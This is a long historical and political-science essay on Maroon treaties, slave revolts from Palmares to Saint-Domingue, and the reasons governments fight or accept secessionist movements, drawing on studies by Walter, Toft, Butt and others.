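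According to Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting*, a dam built in 1963 flooded half of Saamaka territory. Between 1986 and 1990, the army of independent Suriname fought a civil war against young Maroons. By then, the forest and the old peace gave Maroons little protection from the state.

Maroon leaders still regard the treaties as binding. In a 1998 interview for Cultural Survival's *The Ndyuka Treaty Of 1760*, the Ndyuka paramount chief, Gazon Matodja, said that the treaty remained valid and that his people would not give up the freedom it recognised.

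The Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered the Saamaka treaty of 1762 in *Case of Aloeboetoe et al. v. Suriname* (1993), which concerned compensation after soldiers killed Saamaka men. According to an extract published by the human rights organisation CEJIL, the Court held that the treaty would be void today even if it had once been an international treaty, because it required the Saamaka to capture escaped slaves and international law now forbids such agreements. The Saamaka's promise to capture them had helped persuade slaveholders to make peace.

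The Saamaka later won a land case on other grounds. In *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights based the Saamaka's property right on their long use and occupation of the land. Suriname had conceded only a privilege to use it. The state also argued that nobody could be sure who owned the land under Saamaka custom, and that special rights might discriminate against other citizens. The Court found that the Saamaka's clans owned the land, that no clan could sell its share out of the common territory, and that protecting people in a different situation is not necessarily discrimination.

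According to ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname*, the Court ordered Suriname to recognise these rights in law and to review existing concessions to outsiders. Suriname has complied only in part, and Grattan (2026) reports in *Suriname’s Saamaka tribe turns to mapping and documenting* that the main duty, to recognise collective land rights, remains largely unfulfilled. Saamaka men on patrol recently found an abandoned tree-felling machine on a mountain that outsiders were supposed to leave alone.

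A new law has not settled the dispute over collective land rights. In Starnieuws' *Elf jaar na vonnis* (2026), an indigenous group objected that the government's proposal protected only a five-kilometre strip around each village. After the law took effect, the government acknowledged that it still did not recognise these rights and promised more talks, according to Times of Suriname's *Grondenrechten inheemsen en tribalen blijven op onderhandelingstafel*.

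### Palmares and Yanga

Palmares, in north-eastern Brazil, was much larger than any Maroon community in Suriname or Jamaica. St-Hilaire puts its population at 18,000 to 20,000 at its height, across 27,000 square kilometres. He also gives it just over 1,500 households, which would mean at least twelve people in each, so the population and household figures may not describe the same area. The people of Palmares survived repeated attacks from the early seventeenth century onwards and traded with free settlers nearby.

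In 1678, after Portuguese forces had captured members of his family, the ruler Ganga Zumba accepted peace terms from the governor of Pernambuco. People born in Palmares would be free and receive land elsewhere, but those who had escaped to Palmares would be returned to their owners. Ganga Zumba agreed to give up many of the people he led, which Cudjoe later refused to do.

Zumbi, one of Ganga Zumba's commanders and by most accounts his nephew, rejected the agreement and kept fighting. Ganga Zumba moved with some followers to the land promised in the agreement, at Cucaú, but soon died, reportedly by poison. The Portuguese then destroyed that settlement and re-enslaved many of its people. Zumbi had good reason to distrust the offer, but refusing it did not save Palmares. An army under Domingos Jorge Velho captured its main stronghold in 1694, and Portuguese forces killed Zumbi the following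 year. St-Hilaire dates the final destruction to 1697, perhaps because some people held out after the stronghold fell.

A much smaller community in Mexico won a better peace. Its leader, Yanga, had lived free for about thirty years in the mountains near Veracruz, where his people raided travellers and estates. When a Spanish force marched against him in 1609, Yanga sent a captured Spaniard to its commander with terms. He wanted freedom for everyone who had escaped before a set date, and a self-governing town in which no Spaniards except priests could live. In return, his people would send back later runaways for a fee and help defend the colony.

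The Spaniards captured and burned Yanga's settlement, but his people retreated and kept fighting. The Spanish government eventually accepted most of his terms, and by about 1618 the community was moving into a recognised town. The town still exists and is now named after him.

Palmares probably looked more dangerous than Yanga's community because it was larger. The Spaniards could settle a few hundred people in one town near a road, whereas the Portuguese would have had to accept a black state beside their sugar estates or persuade most of its people to leave. Yanga's terms also freed the people already with him, while the accord of 1678 split Ganga Zumba's followers by birthplace. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show whether size or the terms mattered more.

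### Delay in Berbice

The rising in Berbice, a Dutch colony west of Suriname, was a rebellion rather than an escape. It began in February 1763, and within weeks enslaved people controlled most of the plantations. Their leader, Coffij, wrote to Governor van Hoogenheim offering to divide the colony, with the Dutch keeping the part near the coast and the former slaves living freely upriver. This was closer to secession than to marronage, since Coffij wanted to keep land his people already held.

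Van Hoogenheim could not refuse outright, because he had few healthy soldiers and many colonists wanted to abandon Berbice. He told Coffij that he needed instructions from the Netherlands, which would take months to arrive, and kept writing to him. Meanwhile he and the governors of neighbouring colonies appealed for help. Armed ships came to the region, and Crommelin sent about a hundred soldiers from Suriname. His recent treaties with the Ndyuka and the Saamaka had presumably made it easier to spare these troops.

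Coffij did not know how close the Dutch were to leaving. He postponed a full attack while he waited for an answer. When his forces attacked in May, the Dutch drove them back. His followers quarrelled, a rival overthrew him, and he killed himself. A large force from the Netherlands arrived at the end of the year. By 1764 the Dutch had crushed the rising, and they executed more than a hundred people.

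Delay worked for van Hoogenheim because he was weakest in the first few weeks. Coffij would probably have needed to exploit that weakness before the ships arrived. Even a signed agreement might not have lasted, because the dominant power was growing stronger, which again created a commitment problem. Once the reinforcements landed, the Dutch would have had both the means and a strong reason to take back the upper half of the colony.

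### The fort at Prospect Bluff

British troops built a fort at Prospect Bluff, on the Apalachicola river in Spanish Florida, during the War of 1812. When they left in 1815, they gave it and its cannon to black soldiers and their families, many of whom had escaped slavery. Others farmed along the river. Slaveholders in Georgia, just to the north, now faced an armed refuge near their border.

The American general Andrew Jackson demanded that Spain remove the Negro Fort in Spanish Florida, but the Spanish governor had neither the troops nor the orders to do so. In July 1816 American soldiers, gunboats and Creek allies attacked without waiting for him. The defenders refused to surrender. A heated cannonball struck the gunpowder store, and the explosion killed, by the usual American estimate, about 270 of the roughly 320 people inside. Some people who had lived nearby escaped to join the Seminoles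 farther south.

The fort had better weapons than almost any Maroon village, but gunboats could reach it by river, and its people had lost their British protectors. The border offered little safety because Spain could not defend it and the United States was willing to cross it. The Americans could destroy the fort quickly, so they had no need to bargain.

### Drimakos of Chios

An ancient Greek story describes a bargain much like the Maroon treaties. Nymphodorus of Syracuse told it in the third century BC, and Athenaeus copied it more than 400 years later. On the island of Chios, runaway slaves led by Drimakos defeated the citizens' attempts to capture them. Drimakos then proposed a truce under which his followers would take only what they needed, using agreed weights and measures, and seal the storehouses afterwards.

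Drimakos also promised to question every new runaway, keep those whose masters had treated them unbearably and send the others home. Fewer slaves then ran away, supposedly because they feared his judgement. His rule also gave masters a reason to treat slaves less cruelly. The Dutch wanted every runaway back, however their masters had treated them, and the Saamaka treaty of 1762 expressly denied the Maroons the choice of whom to keep.

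The citizens later offered a reward for Drimakos's head. When he grew old, he persuaded a young man he loved to cut it off and claim the money. The thefts then resumed, and the citizens built Drimakos a shrine. The neat ending makes the story doubtful as history. Even if Drimakos existed, we have no version from him or his followers. The story is better evidence that Greek slaveholders could imagine such a truce than that they made one.

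### Why these cases cannot give a success rate

The table gives the main answer in each case, although most governments used more than one. Several of the population figures are rough.

| Place and dates | Size | Answer | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suriname, Saamaka, 1749 | About 1,600 | Attack, then treaty | Presents; based on Jamaica's terms | Collapsed after the massacre |
| Suriname, Ndyuka, 1760 | 2,500–3,000 | Treaty | Autonomy and presents; return of later runaways | Lasting peace; community survives |
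| Suriname, Saamaka, 1762 | 2,500–3,000 | Treaty and division | Similar; no alliance with the Ndyuka against whites | Lasting peace; land rights disputed |
| Suriname, Matawai, 1767 | About 300 | Treaty | Separate peace; right to carry goods to market | Community survives |
| Suriname, Boni, 1765–93 | About 200 at first | Destruction, containment and division | None from the colony | Defeated; descendants survive |
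| Brazil, Palmares, about 1600–1694 | Up to 20,000 | Destruction, with a treaty in 1678 | Freedom only for those born there | Accord failed; Palmares destroyed |
| Mexico, Yanga, about 1580–1618 | A few hundred | Attack, then treaty | Self-governing town; return of later runaways | Town survives |
| Berbice, 1763–64 | Several thousand | Delay, then destruction | Coffij proposed partition | Rising crushed |
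| Florida, Prospect Bluff, 1815–16 | About 320 in the fort | Destruction | Surrender | Fort destroyed |
| Chios, third century BC | Unknown | Truce | Limited thefts; return of some runaways | Ended with Drimakos, if he existed |

A success rate based on how many communities survived would mean very little. Suriname could count as one case, because one colony set the policy, or as five, because each of its five rows in the table had a different result. The rows are also not independent. The Dutch copied Jamaica's treaty, the Ndyuka peace encouraged the Saamaka to seek their own, and the Ndyuka later helped defeat the Boni.

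The larger problem is that historians know most about communities that lasted long enough to frighten a government. Suppose a hundred groups escape, patrols destroy ninety within a year without recording their names, and five of the other ten win treaties. Anyone working from the surviving records would see five successes in ten cases, when the true figure was five in a hundred. Treaties also create more records, including those of presents delivered, payments for returned runaways, and complaints about either.

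Missing records can also hide successes, since communities that were never found had no reason to reveal their location to a governor. The people on the island in the Great Dismal Swamp may have stayed free for generations, but they left almost no written trace. Historians do not know how many groups there were, and they cannot correct the figures by assuming that every unrecorded group failed.

Comparisons within one colony are safer because more circumstances stay the same. The Saamaka negotiated with the same government in 1749 and 1762, and both agreements drew on Jamaica's treaty. By 1762, they had seen the Ndyuka peace last two years, and this time the colony delivered its presents. This comparison is better evidence than any percentage from the table, though it does not prove that the presents alone preserved the peace.

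## Did Maroons want only to escape, or lack the power to do more?

Most Maroon communities never tried to end slavery. Perhaps they had no wish to, or perhaps they knew that an attempt would get them killed. While a community was weak, it would have left the plantations standing in either case. A governor who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should therefore have been just as unsure after ten quiet years.

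The governor learns something about the community's aims only when its prospects change. Suppose a foreign invasion gives it a real chance to bring down the colony. Suppose also that a community that wants only to be left alone would stay out of the fighting 90 per cent of the time, while one biding its time would stay out 30 per cent of the time. If the community stays out, the governor should raise his estimate that it wants only to be left alone from 50 to 75 per cent.

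Jamaica's treaty Maroons had a chance like this in Tacky's Revolt, but fought for the planters. Suriname's had one in 1772, when a new rebellion sent most of the planters fleeing to the capital, but they stayed out. Genovese (1979), in *From Rebellion to Revolution*, thinks Suriname's treaty Maroons probably sympathised with the rebels and could have decided the outcome by joining them. However, the Maroons in both colonies had already made peace, and their governments were paying them or sending them goods. A community that would gladly have destroyed the colony in 1750 might have had too much to lose by 1772, so its restraint is weaker evidence of its original aims than the governor's arithmetic suggests. Coffij's offer to divide Berbice is somewhat better evidence of a limited aim, since his side held most of the plantations when he made it, though he also had reason to fear Dutch reinforcements.

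The absence of revolt is just as ambiguous, since it can reflect poor odds of success rather than contentment. Vujcic (2023) counts only three known cases of anything like a slave revolt in ancient Greece, or four with the doubtful story of Drimakos, and argues that revolts were rare because they were unlikely to succeed.

Genovese asks whether slaves in the United States were unwilling to rise in large numbers or simply unable, and concludes that the question "ultimately collapses into absurdity". People who learn over generations that revolt is almost certain to fail will choose not to try and put their effort into surviving. This is also a problem for the governor's arithmetic, which assumes that a group's aims stay fixed while its power changes.

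### Genovese's turning point

The American Marxist historian Eugene Genovese argued that until the late eighteenth century, rebels and Maroons mostly tried to withdraw from slave society and restore an older social order. They often thought of this order as African, though in practice they were creating something new. After the revolution that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791, he argued, rebels increasingly tried to abolish slavery as a system and to win black people a place among modern nations. He linked this change to the ideas of liberty and equality that the American and French revolutions had spread. He warned against applying this division too rigidly, because hints of the later aims appeared before the 1790s and revolts of the older kind continued afterwards.

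Palmares supports Genovese's view. Its people welcomed runaways but enslaved those they had to take from plantations by force, and freed these captives if they volunteered for raids. A Maroon leader at Suriname's peace talks advised the planters to stop leaving their slaves to drunken managers and overseers if they wanted no new gangs of rebels. Genovese reads this speech, which the soldier John Stedman recorded, as a willingness to leave slavery intact. He may be right, but a man negotiating peace with slaveholders was unlikely to tell them he hoped to abolish slavery.

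The behaviour of maroons in Saint-Domingue is harder to attribute to a lack of power. They sometimes sided with whites against Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who came to rule the colony, and they greeted Napoleon's army as allies when it came to restore slavery. Genovese can explain this only by supposing that they wanted above all to protect their autonomy from any central power, black or white. They may have misjudged the army's purpose. Still, some of them fought a government that had ended slavery when they could have supported it.

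Much of Genovese's own book, however, explains revolts by opportunity. Revolts were more likely where estates held one or two hundred slaves rather than about twenty, where black people far outnumbered white people, and where the ruling class was divided. He points out that a Maroon leader could break off a fight, survive a defeat and learn from it, while the leader of a revolt usually had to stake everything on one attempt by inexperienced fighters. Someone who wanted to end slavery might therefore have fled to the woods first.

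This makes the timing of his turning point hard to interpret. The French Revolution spread the language of rights, but it also set Saint-Domingue's rulers against one another. Rebels after 1791 may have had new aims, or the same aims as earlier rebels and a better chance of achieving them.

### Was flight already revolutionary?

The political theorist Cedric Robinson replied to Genovese in *Black Marxism* (1983). According to *Transforming Rebellion into Revolution* (Bruno 2021), Robinson treated marronage as the best example of a radical tradition that black people had made for themselves, without needing European revolutions to inspire it. On this view, people who built a free community outside the plantation system were already opposing that system.

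Historians of Haiti have moved partly towards Robinson's view. According to *Debating the Haitian Revolution and ‘Kongomania’*, scholars over the past thirty years have shifted from treating the revolution as largely an extension of the French one to seeing it from the perspective of Africa and Africans. If they are right, Genovese overstated the French Revolution's influence, though rebels' aims could still have changed in the 1790s for other reasons. French and African influences also seem hard to separate. In *Avengers of the New World*, Dubois describes a rebel whom white soldiers captured and executed a few weeks into the uprising. He was carrying French pamphlets about the Rights of Man, a packet of tinder, and a small sack of hair, herbs and bone that served as a charm.

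Bruno is uneasy with both writers. He asks what is wrong with "mere" rebellion, and suspects that even its defenders feel they must call it revolution for it to count. His question is useful here because Robinson's claim is about what marronage meant, and could be entirely right even if no Maroon ever planned to overthrow a government.

Neil Roberts's *Freedom as Marronage* widens the meaning of flight further. Its central claim, in the publisher's account, is that freedom lies in the passage out of slavery itself, as a kind of perpetual flight. According to Martel's *Stages of Freedom*, Roberts adds two larger forms to the usual petit and grand marronage. In sovereign marronage, fleeing slaves become a revolutionary force and overthrow the political order. Small Axe's *The Promise of Freedom and the Predicament of Marronage* explains that Roberts finds this form under Louverture, a lawgiver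 who granted and protected freedom but stood apart from the people he had freed and could rule them despotically. Roberts ranks the other form, sociogenic marronage, higher and associates it with Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who made Haiti an independent state.

Roberts's theory does little to distinguish escape from overthrow, because his concept of flight includes both. Under it, the fact that slaves had run away would not rule out an attempt at overthrow. The theory also doesn't fit treaty Maroons well, since they settled down and began catching people who were still fleeing.

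### The offer in Saint-Domingue

Saint-Domingue is a better test than most because slaves there went from almost no power to a great deal within months. Dubois reports that the conspirators of August 1791 chose a day when the colony's assembly was due to meet in the main northern town, Le Cap, which suggests that they hoped to kill the colony's political leaders together. Early in the rising, one group offered to surrender if all the slaves were freed. The French offered only to pardon those who went back to work and denounced their leaders, and the insurgents killed six of the nine people who brought this answer.

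By late November the two main surviving leaders, Jean-François and Georges Biassou, were asking for much less. Thousands of insurgents had died, many of the rest were hungry or ill, and troops might soon arrive from France. Three commissioners had just come from Paris with news of an amnesty for "acts of revolution". The leaders proposed that the colony free several hundred officers of their choosing and pardon everyone else. In return they would lead the other insurgents back to the plantations and, with the help of royal troops, pursue any who refused. They later asked for better treatment of slaves and an end to the plantation dungeons.

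These terms closely resembled a Maroon treaty, but the planter-dominated assembly refused to negotiate with rebel slaves. When Jean-François came to meet the commissioners, a planter struck him. The insurgents released their white prisoners, but after the talks failed they were attacking again by mid-January. One commissioner later judged that the colony had lost a major chance to end the rising. French commissioners declared slavery abolished in 1793, and France confirmed this the next year. After Napoleon's army failed to restore slavery, Haiti became independent on 1 January 1804, as The New York Review of Books notes.

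The leaders may have been sincere in asking for so little. Jean-François told Gros, a white prisoner who served as his secretary, that he was not fighting for general liberty and thought it impossible, but he might have said that to any white man he hoped to negotiate through. *Documents sur l'insurrection des esclaves de Saint-Domingue* (Benot, 2005) provides better evidence from Biassou's private letters of 1792, when the rebels ruled a large part of the north. A parish priest, Delahaye, was still keeping slaves there with Biassou's agreement. That December, Biassou sent one of them back, explaining that he had taken the man for a runaway and held him for punishment.

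A letter of July 1792 from the two leaders did demand general liberty. Roume, a French commissioner, attributed the demand to the priest Delahaye. Benot gives reason to doubt this attribution, since Delahaye had earlier tried to make the hunt for runaways more effective. If the leaders meant what the letter said, they were demanding considerably more than they had seven months earlier, and Biassou was not yet granting general liberty in the territory he controlled.

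Many of their followers had wanted more from the start. When a delegation that included Toussaint took the white prisoners to Le Cap, a crowd with swords stopped it and denounced the peace and their own generals. Dubois thinks a deal might have led to open conflict between the leaders and the people they claimed to speak for. So the peace might not have held even if the planters had accepted the deal.

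The followers did not all want the same thing either. Many expected three free days a week, which they believed the king had already granted. In 1792, slaves on two of Madame de Mauger's plantations in the west drove out the white managers but did not leave. One of them, Philipeau, took over her indigo plantation and wrote to her in France as a loyal servant, reporting that three children had been born on the plantation since the revolution and that her property was growing. These slaves had neither escaped nor openly claimed their freedom, but Madame de Mauger had lost control of both estates.

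Toussaint supported the limited offer in 1791, and a decade later he ruled a colony without slavery. He may have hidden his aims at first, or he may have come to want general emancipation once it looked possible. The planters could not have told which from the terms he supported.

### Spartacus and the Alps

Historians have a similar argument about Spartacus, the gladiator who led an army of slaves against Rome from 73 to 71 BC. His war was a mass escape attempt if he meant to leave Italy, but closer to a revolution if he stayed by choice.

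Even Plutarch, the ancient writer who gives Spartacus the clearest plan of escape, explains that plan by weakness. In his account, reproduced in Livius' *Plutarch on Spartacus*, Spartacus won several battles but could not expect to defeat the whole power of Rome, so he headed for the Alps to let his men go home to Thrace and Gaul. His men, who were numerous and confident, preferred to ravage Italy.

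The historian Appian, in Livius' *Appian on Spartacus*, also describes Spartacus as eager to reach the Alps. After beating two Roman armies, though, Spartacus marches on Rome with 120,000 men, then abandons the march because he is not yet strong enough and no town has joined him. Both authors wrote in the second century AD and relied on older accounts, so where they agree they may only be repeating the same source.

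Schiavone (2013), in *Spartacus*, argues that the aim was to incite Italy to revolt against Rome. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, his case is that poor free peasants joined the army as well as slaves, and that Spartacus passed up several chances to march for the Alps. Plutarch describes one such chance, when Spartacus defeated the governor blocking the way north and then turned back. The missed chances count against the idea that the whole army wanted to leave, but Plutarch gives another explanation for them, that Spartacus wanted to go and his men refused.

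Spartacus could have wanted to break Rome without wanting to abolish slavery. The Maclean's article *Our review of Aldo Schiavone's latest book* points out that he made captured Roman soldiers fight to the death for his army's amusement. The classicist Theresa Urbainczyk has suggested that some ancient slaves may have hoped for a society without slavery, but the reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2009) was not convinced that she had shown it. Whatever his aims, Rome had good reason to fear Spartacus. Near the end of the revolt, he offered to negotiate with the Roman commander, Crassus, who refused, and the Romans crucified 6,000 survivors along the road to Capua.

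### Why a peaceful enclave was still a threat

A colonial governor would have had reason to fight Maroons even if he knew they had no wish to harm the colony. Palmares made agreements with some nearby planters, who traded with it in return for freedom from raids. Genovese thinks these alliances must always have been shaky, because as long as Palmares existed, slaves on those planters' estates knew they had somewhere to run.

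A colony could lose many more workers than a Maroon community had members. In a hypothetical colony with 50,000 slaves, there might be a settlement of 300 people nearby who never raid anyone. If the sight of them living free persuades one more slave in a hundred to run away each year, the colony loses another 500 workers each year, even if the settlers neither invite the runaways nor take them in.

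Slaveholders could not easily keep news of revolts quiet. Genovese describes how a report of the 1733 rising on St John reached Nevis through the French islands, and concludes from testimony about an 1831 revolt in Jamaica that white people talked too much in front of their slaves. He adds that plantation slaves learned more about black people's fighting ability from a Maroon victory over white troops than they could from any abolitionist pamphlet.

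In Fearon's terms, the example makes peace worth less to the government. In the earlier dispute over a valley worth 100, the government valued war at 60 and the community would let it have up to 80. Suppose that any peace leaving the community free also reduces the government's payoff by 25, because of new escapes and unrest, and for simplicity that the value of war stays the same. The government then needs a share of 85 to do as well as it would by fighting. That is more than the community will give, so the bargaining range disappears, even though neither side has lied and the community does not want to take over the colony.

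If the community agrees to return runaways, and this cuts the cost from 25 to 5, the government needs only 65 and a settlement is possible again. The clause keeps the community small and also makes clear to people on the plantations that they can't gain freedom by joining the Maroons. According to Ptak, Robert Dallas wrote in 1803 that most slaves hated Jamaica's Maroons. Ptak also cites a historian's view that the Maroons had come to see themselves as separate from slaves and hostile to them. The slaves' hatred of the Maroons was one of the benefits slaveholders got from the treaty.

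Haiti could not reassure slaveholders in this way. *Haiti Im Sorry* (2017) argues that Haiti's symbolic value to black people elsewhere was a primary reason slaveholders and white governments isolated it. They also had to consider its violent origins, so Haiti's case cannot show how they would have treated a black state that had never fought them.

The case of a smaller group in Saint-Domingue comes closer to showing, apart from other motives, the fear that other slaves would follow such a group's example. In 1791 several hundred rebel slaves in the west fought for the free people of colour, many of whom owned property but had no political rights. Their allies promised them freedom and nicknamed them the Swiss, after the French king's mercenaries. When the free people of colour made a short-lived peace with the whites that autumn, many of them proposed freeing the Swiss if they served eight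 years in the rural police, which hunted runaways.

The white radicals of Port-au-Prince objected that freeing rebels would set a bad precedent, and the leaders of the free people of colour gave way. According to Dubois, the colony then deported the Swiss, and the ship's captain abandoned them on the coast of Jamaica. After the British sent them back, sixty were executed, and most of the others died of illness and hunger on a prison ship. Having the Swiss catch runaways for eight years would have been very useful to slaveholders, but the Swiss had already marched through Port-au-Prince in the victory procession, reportedly telling the slaves there, "If you had done like us, the country would be ours!"

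## When do governments let a breakaway territory live?

Planters feared a free settlement in the hills because their other slaves might join it or copy it. Governments have a similar worry about secession, even when the people leaving don't want to overthrow them. In April 1861 Jefferson Davis, president of the southern states that had just left the United States, told the Confederate congress that "all we ask is to be let alone". Abraham Lincoln had already argued in his inaugural address that March that if a minority could leave whenever it lost, part of that minority would later leave it too. Northern armies destroyed the Confederacy within about four years.

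Davis may well have meant it, since the Confederacy had no plan to govern the North. But about 3.5 million slaves lived in the Confederate states, which seceded to keep them enslaved. Mississippi's convention mentioned slavery in the second sentence of its declaration. A group can sincerely ask to be let alone and still want autonomy so that it can rule other people inside its borders.

### Fear of the next claimant

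The political scientist Barbara Walter built a theory around a worry like Lincoln's. Suppose a country has five regions, each worth 10 to the government, and a war to keep any one of them would do the government 25 in damage. If only one region could ever leave, the government should let it go. But if its departure would prompt the other four to leave as well, the government would lose 50, so it does better to fight if the war would frighten the others into staying. It then goes to war with the first region that asks to leave, for reasons that have little to do with that region's own value. Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* explains Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh this way, as warnings to the country's other minorities.

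The theory depends on regions not knowing how determined the government is. Even a government unwilling to fight a long war has good reason to fight the first challenger, because other regions may then think it is more determined than it is.

*Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) tests this on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were less likely to make concessions when their country had more ethnic groups, each a possible future claimant, and when the land that others might later claim was more valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third. By the paper's main estimate, a movement with a 41 per cent chance of winning some concession would have about a 23 per cent chance if the country had five more ethnic groups and nothing else changed.

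Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, re-examined the evidence with a much longer list of movements. They found 464 between 1945 and 2012, in 120 countries, counting groups that wanted more self-rule as well as those that wanted a state. Earlier lists had missed more than half of these, especially the peaceful ones, and gaps in the data had left Walter with only 86 movements to analyse. She had also missed many concessions. For example, she coded the Nagas and the Tripuris as receiving nothing, although India gave each group its own state within the federation.

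The table compares Walter's coding with two versions of theirs. The broad version counts promises and partial reforms, and the strict one counts only concessions that a government carried out almost in full.

| | Walter | Sambanis and colleagues, broad | Sambanis and colleagues, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements with no concession | 59% | 4% | 16% |
| Movements that won autonomy | 27% | 73% | 43% |
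| Effect of one more ethnic group on concessions | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The percentages cover the 51 movements that both studies coded. The last row comes from running Walter's statistical model three times, with the new coding replacing hers where possible. Only her estimate of −0.10 is distinguishable from zero. When Sambanis and colleagues ran a similar model on a random sample of their movements, the sign flipped. On the strict measure the estimate was +0.08, so governments with more ethnic groups conceded more.

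The broad coding overstates some concessions. It counts Morocco's 1988 agreement to a referendum in Western Sahara as an independence concession, although Morocco never held the referendum. But the strict coding removes most such cases, and Walter's result disappears under that coding too.

A better defence of Walter is that the new data mostly concern autonomy. Of the 303 concessions in the random sample, 242 gave or promised autonomy and only 10 involved independence. A government might readily grant regional parliaments and still fear the precedent of letting one region leave, but ten cases are too few to tell. The difference between autonomy and independence probably also explains why Sambanis and colleagues found violence in only 150 of their 464 movements, although another political scientist, Ahsan Butt, told E-International Relations that most states at most times respond to separatists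 by fighting. Butt was talking about people who want a new state, and many of the 464 movements wanted something less.

### Rewards for fighting

If governments are right to fear precedents, other groups should rebel after one group wins a concession. Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, looked for this pattern between 1989 and 2004 and found none, within countries or across borders.

Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, think that concessions to one ethnic group encourage others to rebel only under certain conditions. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013 and separated concessions made after fighting from those made without it. When one group won autonomy after a war, other groups became more likely to start wars of their own, but only if they had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. Their risk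 rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, a large increase given how rarely new civil wars start, and the effect faded to almost nothing after ten years. Autonomy granted in peacetime did not seem to make other groups more likely to rebel.

In the 1950s Jawaharlal Nehru's government redrew India's state boundaries along linguistic lines, but dealt only with leaders who rejected violence. More groups then asked peacefully for states. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and armed movements spread across the north-east. In 1989 a rebel leader from the Bodo people said his group had taken up arms because New Delhi signed agreements only with those who showed their force.

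The finding is less secure than the India example suggests. Few peacetime concessions were followed by new wars, but the estimate for them is so imprecise that Bormann and Savun can distinguish it from the post-war estimate only with a lenient statistical test. Governments may also concede early mainly in places that were never close to war. Still, a government that expects to concede eventually should do it before fighting starts. It loses fairly little by conceding early, and holding out for a few years before giving way shows other groups that fighting wins concessions.

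Fearon's *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* had raised a similar objection to partition as a cure for ethnic wars. It argues that no partition can be judged on its own merits, because it also changes the incentives of groups elsewhere. If outsiders grant a state once enough people have died, a movement that wants one has a reason to raise the death toll to that level.

Indonesia's experience partly supports both sides. East Timor's vote to leave in August 1999 set a precedent for Aceh, where an enormous crowd was demanding the same kind of vote within three months. But Indonesia refused the Acehnese a referendum, settled with them on autonomy in 2005, and has not lost another province.

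### Homelands and lines on the map

Most ethnic groups never ask to leave, so the number of groups in a country is a crude measure of how many regions might secede. In *The Geography of Ethnic Violence* (2003), Monica Toft looks instead at where groups live. A group that forms a majority in its homeland tends to regard that land as indivisible, something it cannot share or trade without losing its identity. The government of a country with many peoples comes to regard its territory as indivisible because it fears that letting one group leave would set a precedent for others. Toft expects war when both sides take this view, but they can bargain if either will accept a division of powers.

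She compared Tatarstan and Chechnya, which both claimed sovereignty as the Soviet Union collapsed. Tatars made up only about half of Tatarstan's population, and most of Russia's Tatars lived elsewhere, so independence would have left them outside the new state. Tatarstan signed a power-sharing treaty with Moscow in February 1994. Chechens were a clear majority in Chechnya and insisted on independence, and Russia invaded that December.

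Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, and Toft's cases don't really contradict him. Moscow offered the same sort of deal in both places, but the two groups differed in how much they would give up for it. Calling something indivisible is a position people take, sometimes for excellent strategic reasons, and they can change it. Indonesia, for example, fought for decades to keep East Timor before letting it vote.

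The end of the Cold War brought almost two dozen new states, according to *Self-Determination, Secession, and Civil War* (Toft 2012). To explain which regions gained independence, Ryan Griffiths argues that governments look for a way to release some claimants without releasing all of them, and usually find it in their own administrative divisions. Russia accepted the independence of the other fourteen Soviet union republics, which had formally been its equals. Chechnya, like Tatarstan and many others, had been an autonomous republic inside Russia, one rank lower, so releasing the union republics did not commit Moscow to releasing the autonomous ones. As Bormann and Savun summarise his argument, a movement's chances depend more on how many other claimants have administrative units like its own than on the total number of ethnic groups.

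This fixes a weakness in Walter's theory, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to leave. Soviet planners had assigned regions their ranks decades earlier, for their own purposes, so a people's prospects in 1991 could depend on the rank an official had given their region in the 1920s.

### From province to neighbour

These explanations all concern a government's other regions. Butt (2017), in *Why Do States Fight Some Secessionists but Not Others?*, focuses on external threats. When a province secedes, the state at once loses land, people and taxes to a new neighbour. The new country might promise to be friendly, but nobody can hold it to that promise after it has raised an army and found allies. This is a commitment problem in which the dominant power is the side that fears the other's future strength. Butt expects governments to fight when they have armed rivals nearby or when hostility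 between the two peoples makes a later war likely, and to fight most brutally when a rival state is already helping the separatists.

Norway's departure from Sweden in 1905 is what the theory predicts when the fear is small. The two kingdoms had shared a king since 1814, but Norway had its own constitution and parliament and an undisputed border. They quarrelled over whether Norway could have its own consuls abroad. On 7 June the Norwegian parliament declared the union over, and in August Norwegian voters agreed by 368,208 to 184. Both countries then moved troops towards the border.

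The negotiators who met at Karlstad that autumn spent much of their time on forts. Norway agreed to dismantle most of its newer border fortifications, and the two sides created a neutral zone where neither could keep forces. They also agreed to send future disputes to arbitration, and settled the grazing rights of reindeer herders who crossed the frontier. Sweden recognised Norway in October. Swedish officers could inspect the demolition of the forts, which made it worth much more to Sweden than a Norwegian promise never to threaten it.

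Norway had nearly everything in its favour, which makes it a poor test of any one theory. Sweden had no other region waiting to leave, so it had no reason to fear setting a precedent. Norway already had an administrative border, and few Swedes thought of it as part of their homeland. But the case shows that a government will sometimes accept a full loss of control when the departing side gives up the particular weapons the government fears.

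### How de facto states end

Many territories break away without anyone's agreement. They have their own governments and soldiers but little or no recognition, and scholars call them de facto states. Adrian Florea's dataset lists 34 of them between 1945 and 2011. Building mostly on Florea's work, Mylonas (2019) counts 25 still in existence, more than ten that have disappeared and only three that became recognised states.

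About two in three had therefore survived, but that figure overstates separatists' chances. Florea includes a territory only if it lasted at least two years, so the list omits every attempt that a government crushed in its first months. The Maroon records have the same bias. "Disappeared" also covers very different endings. Nigeria starved and defeated Biafra, and Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers' state, but Gagauzia gave up its claim to independence in exchange for autonomy within Moldova and has kept its own elected governor.

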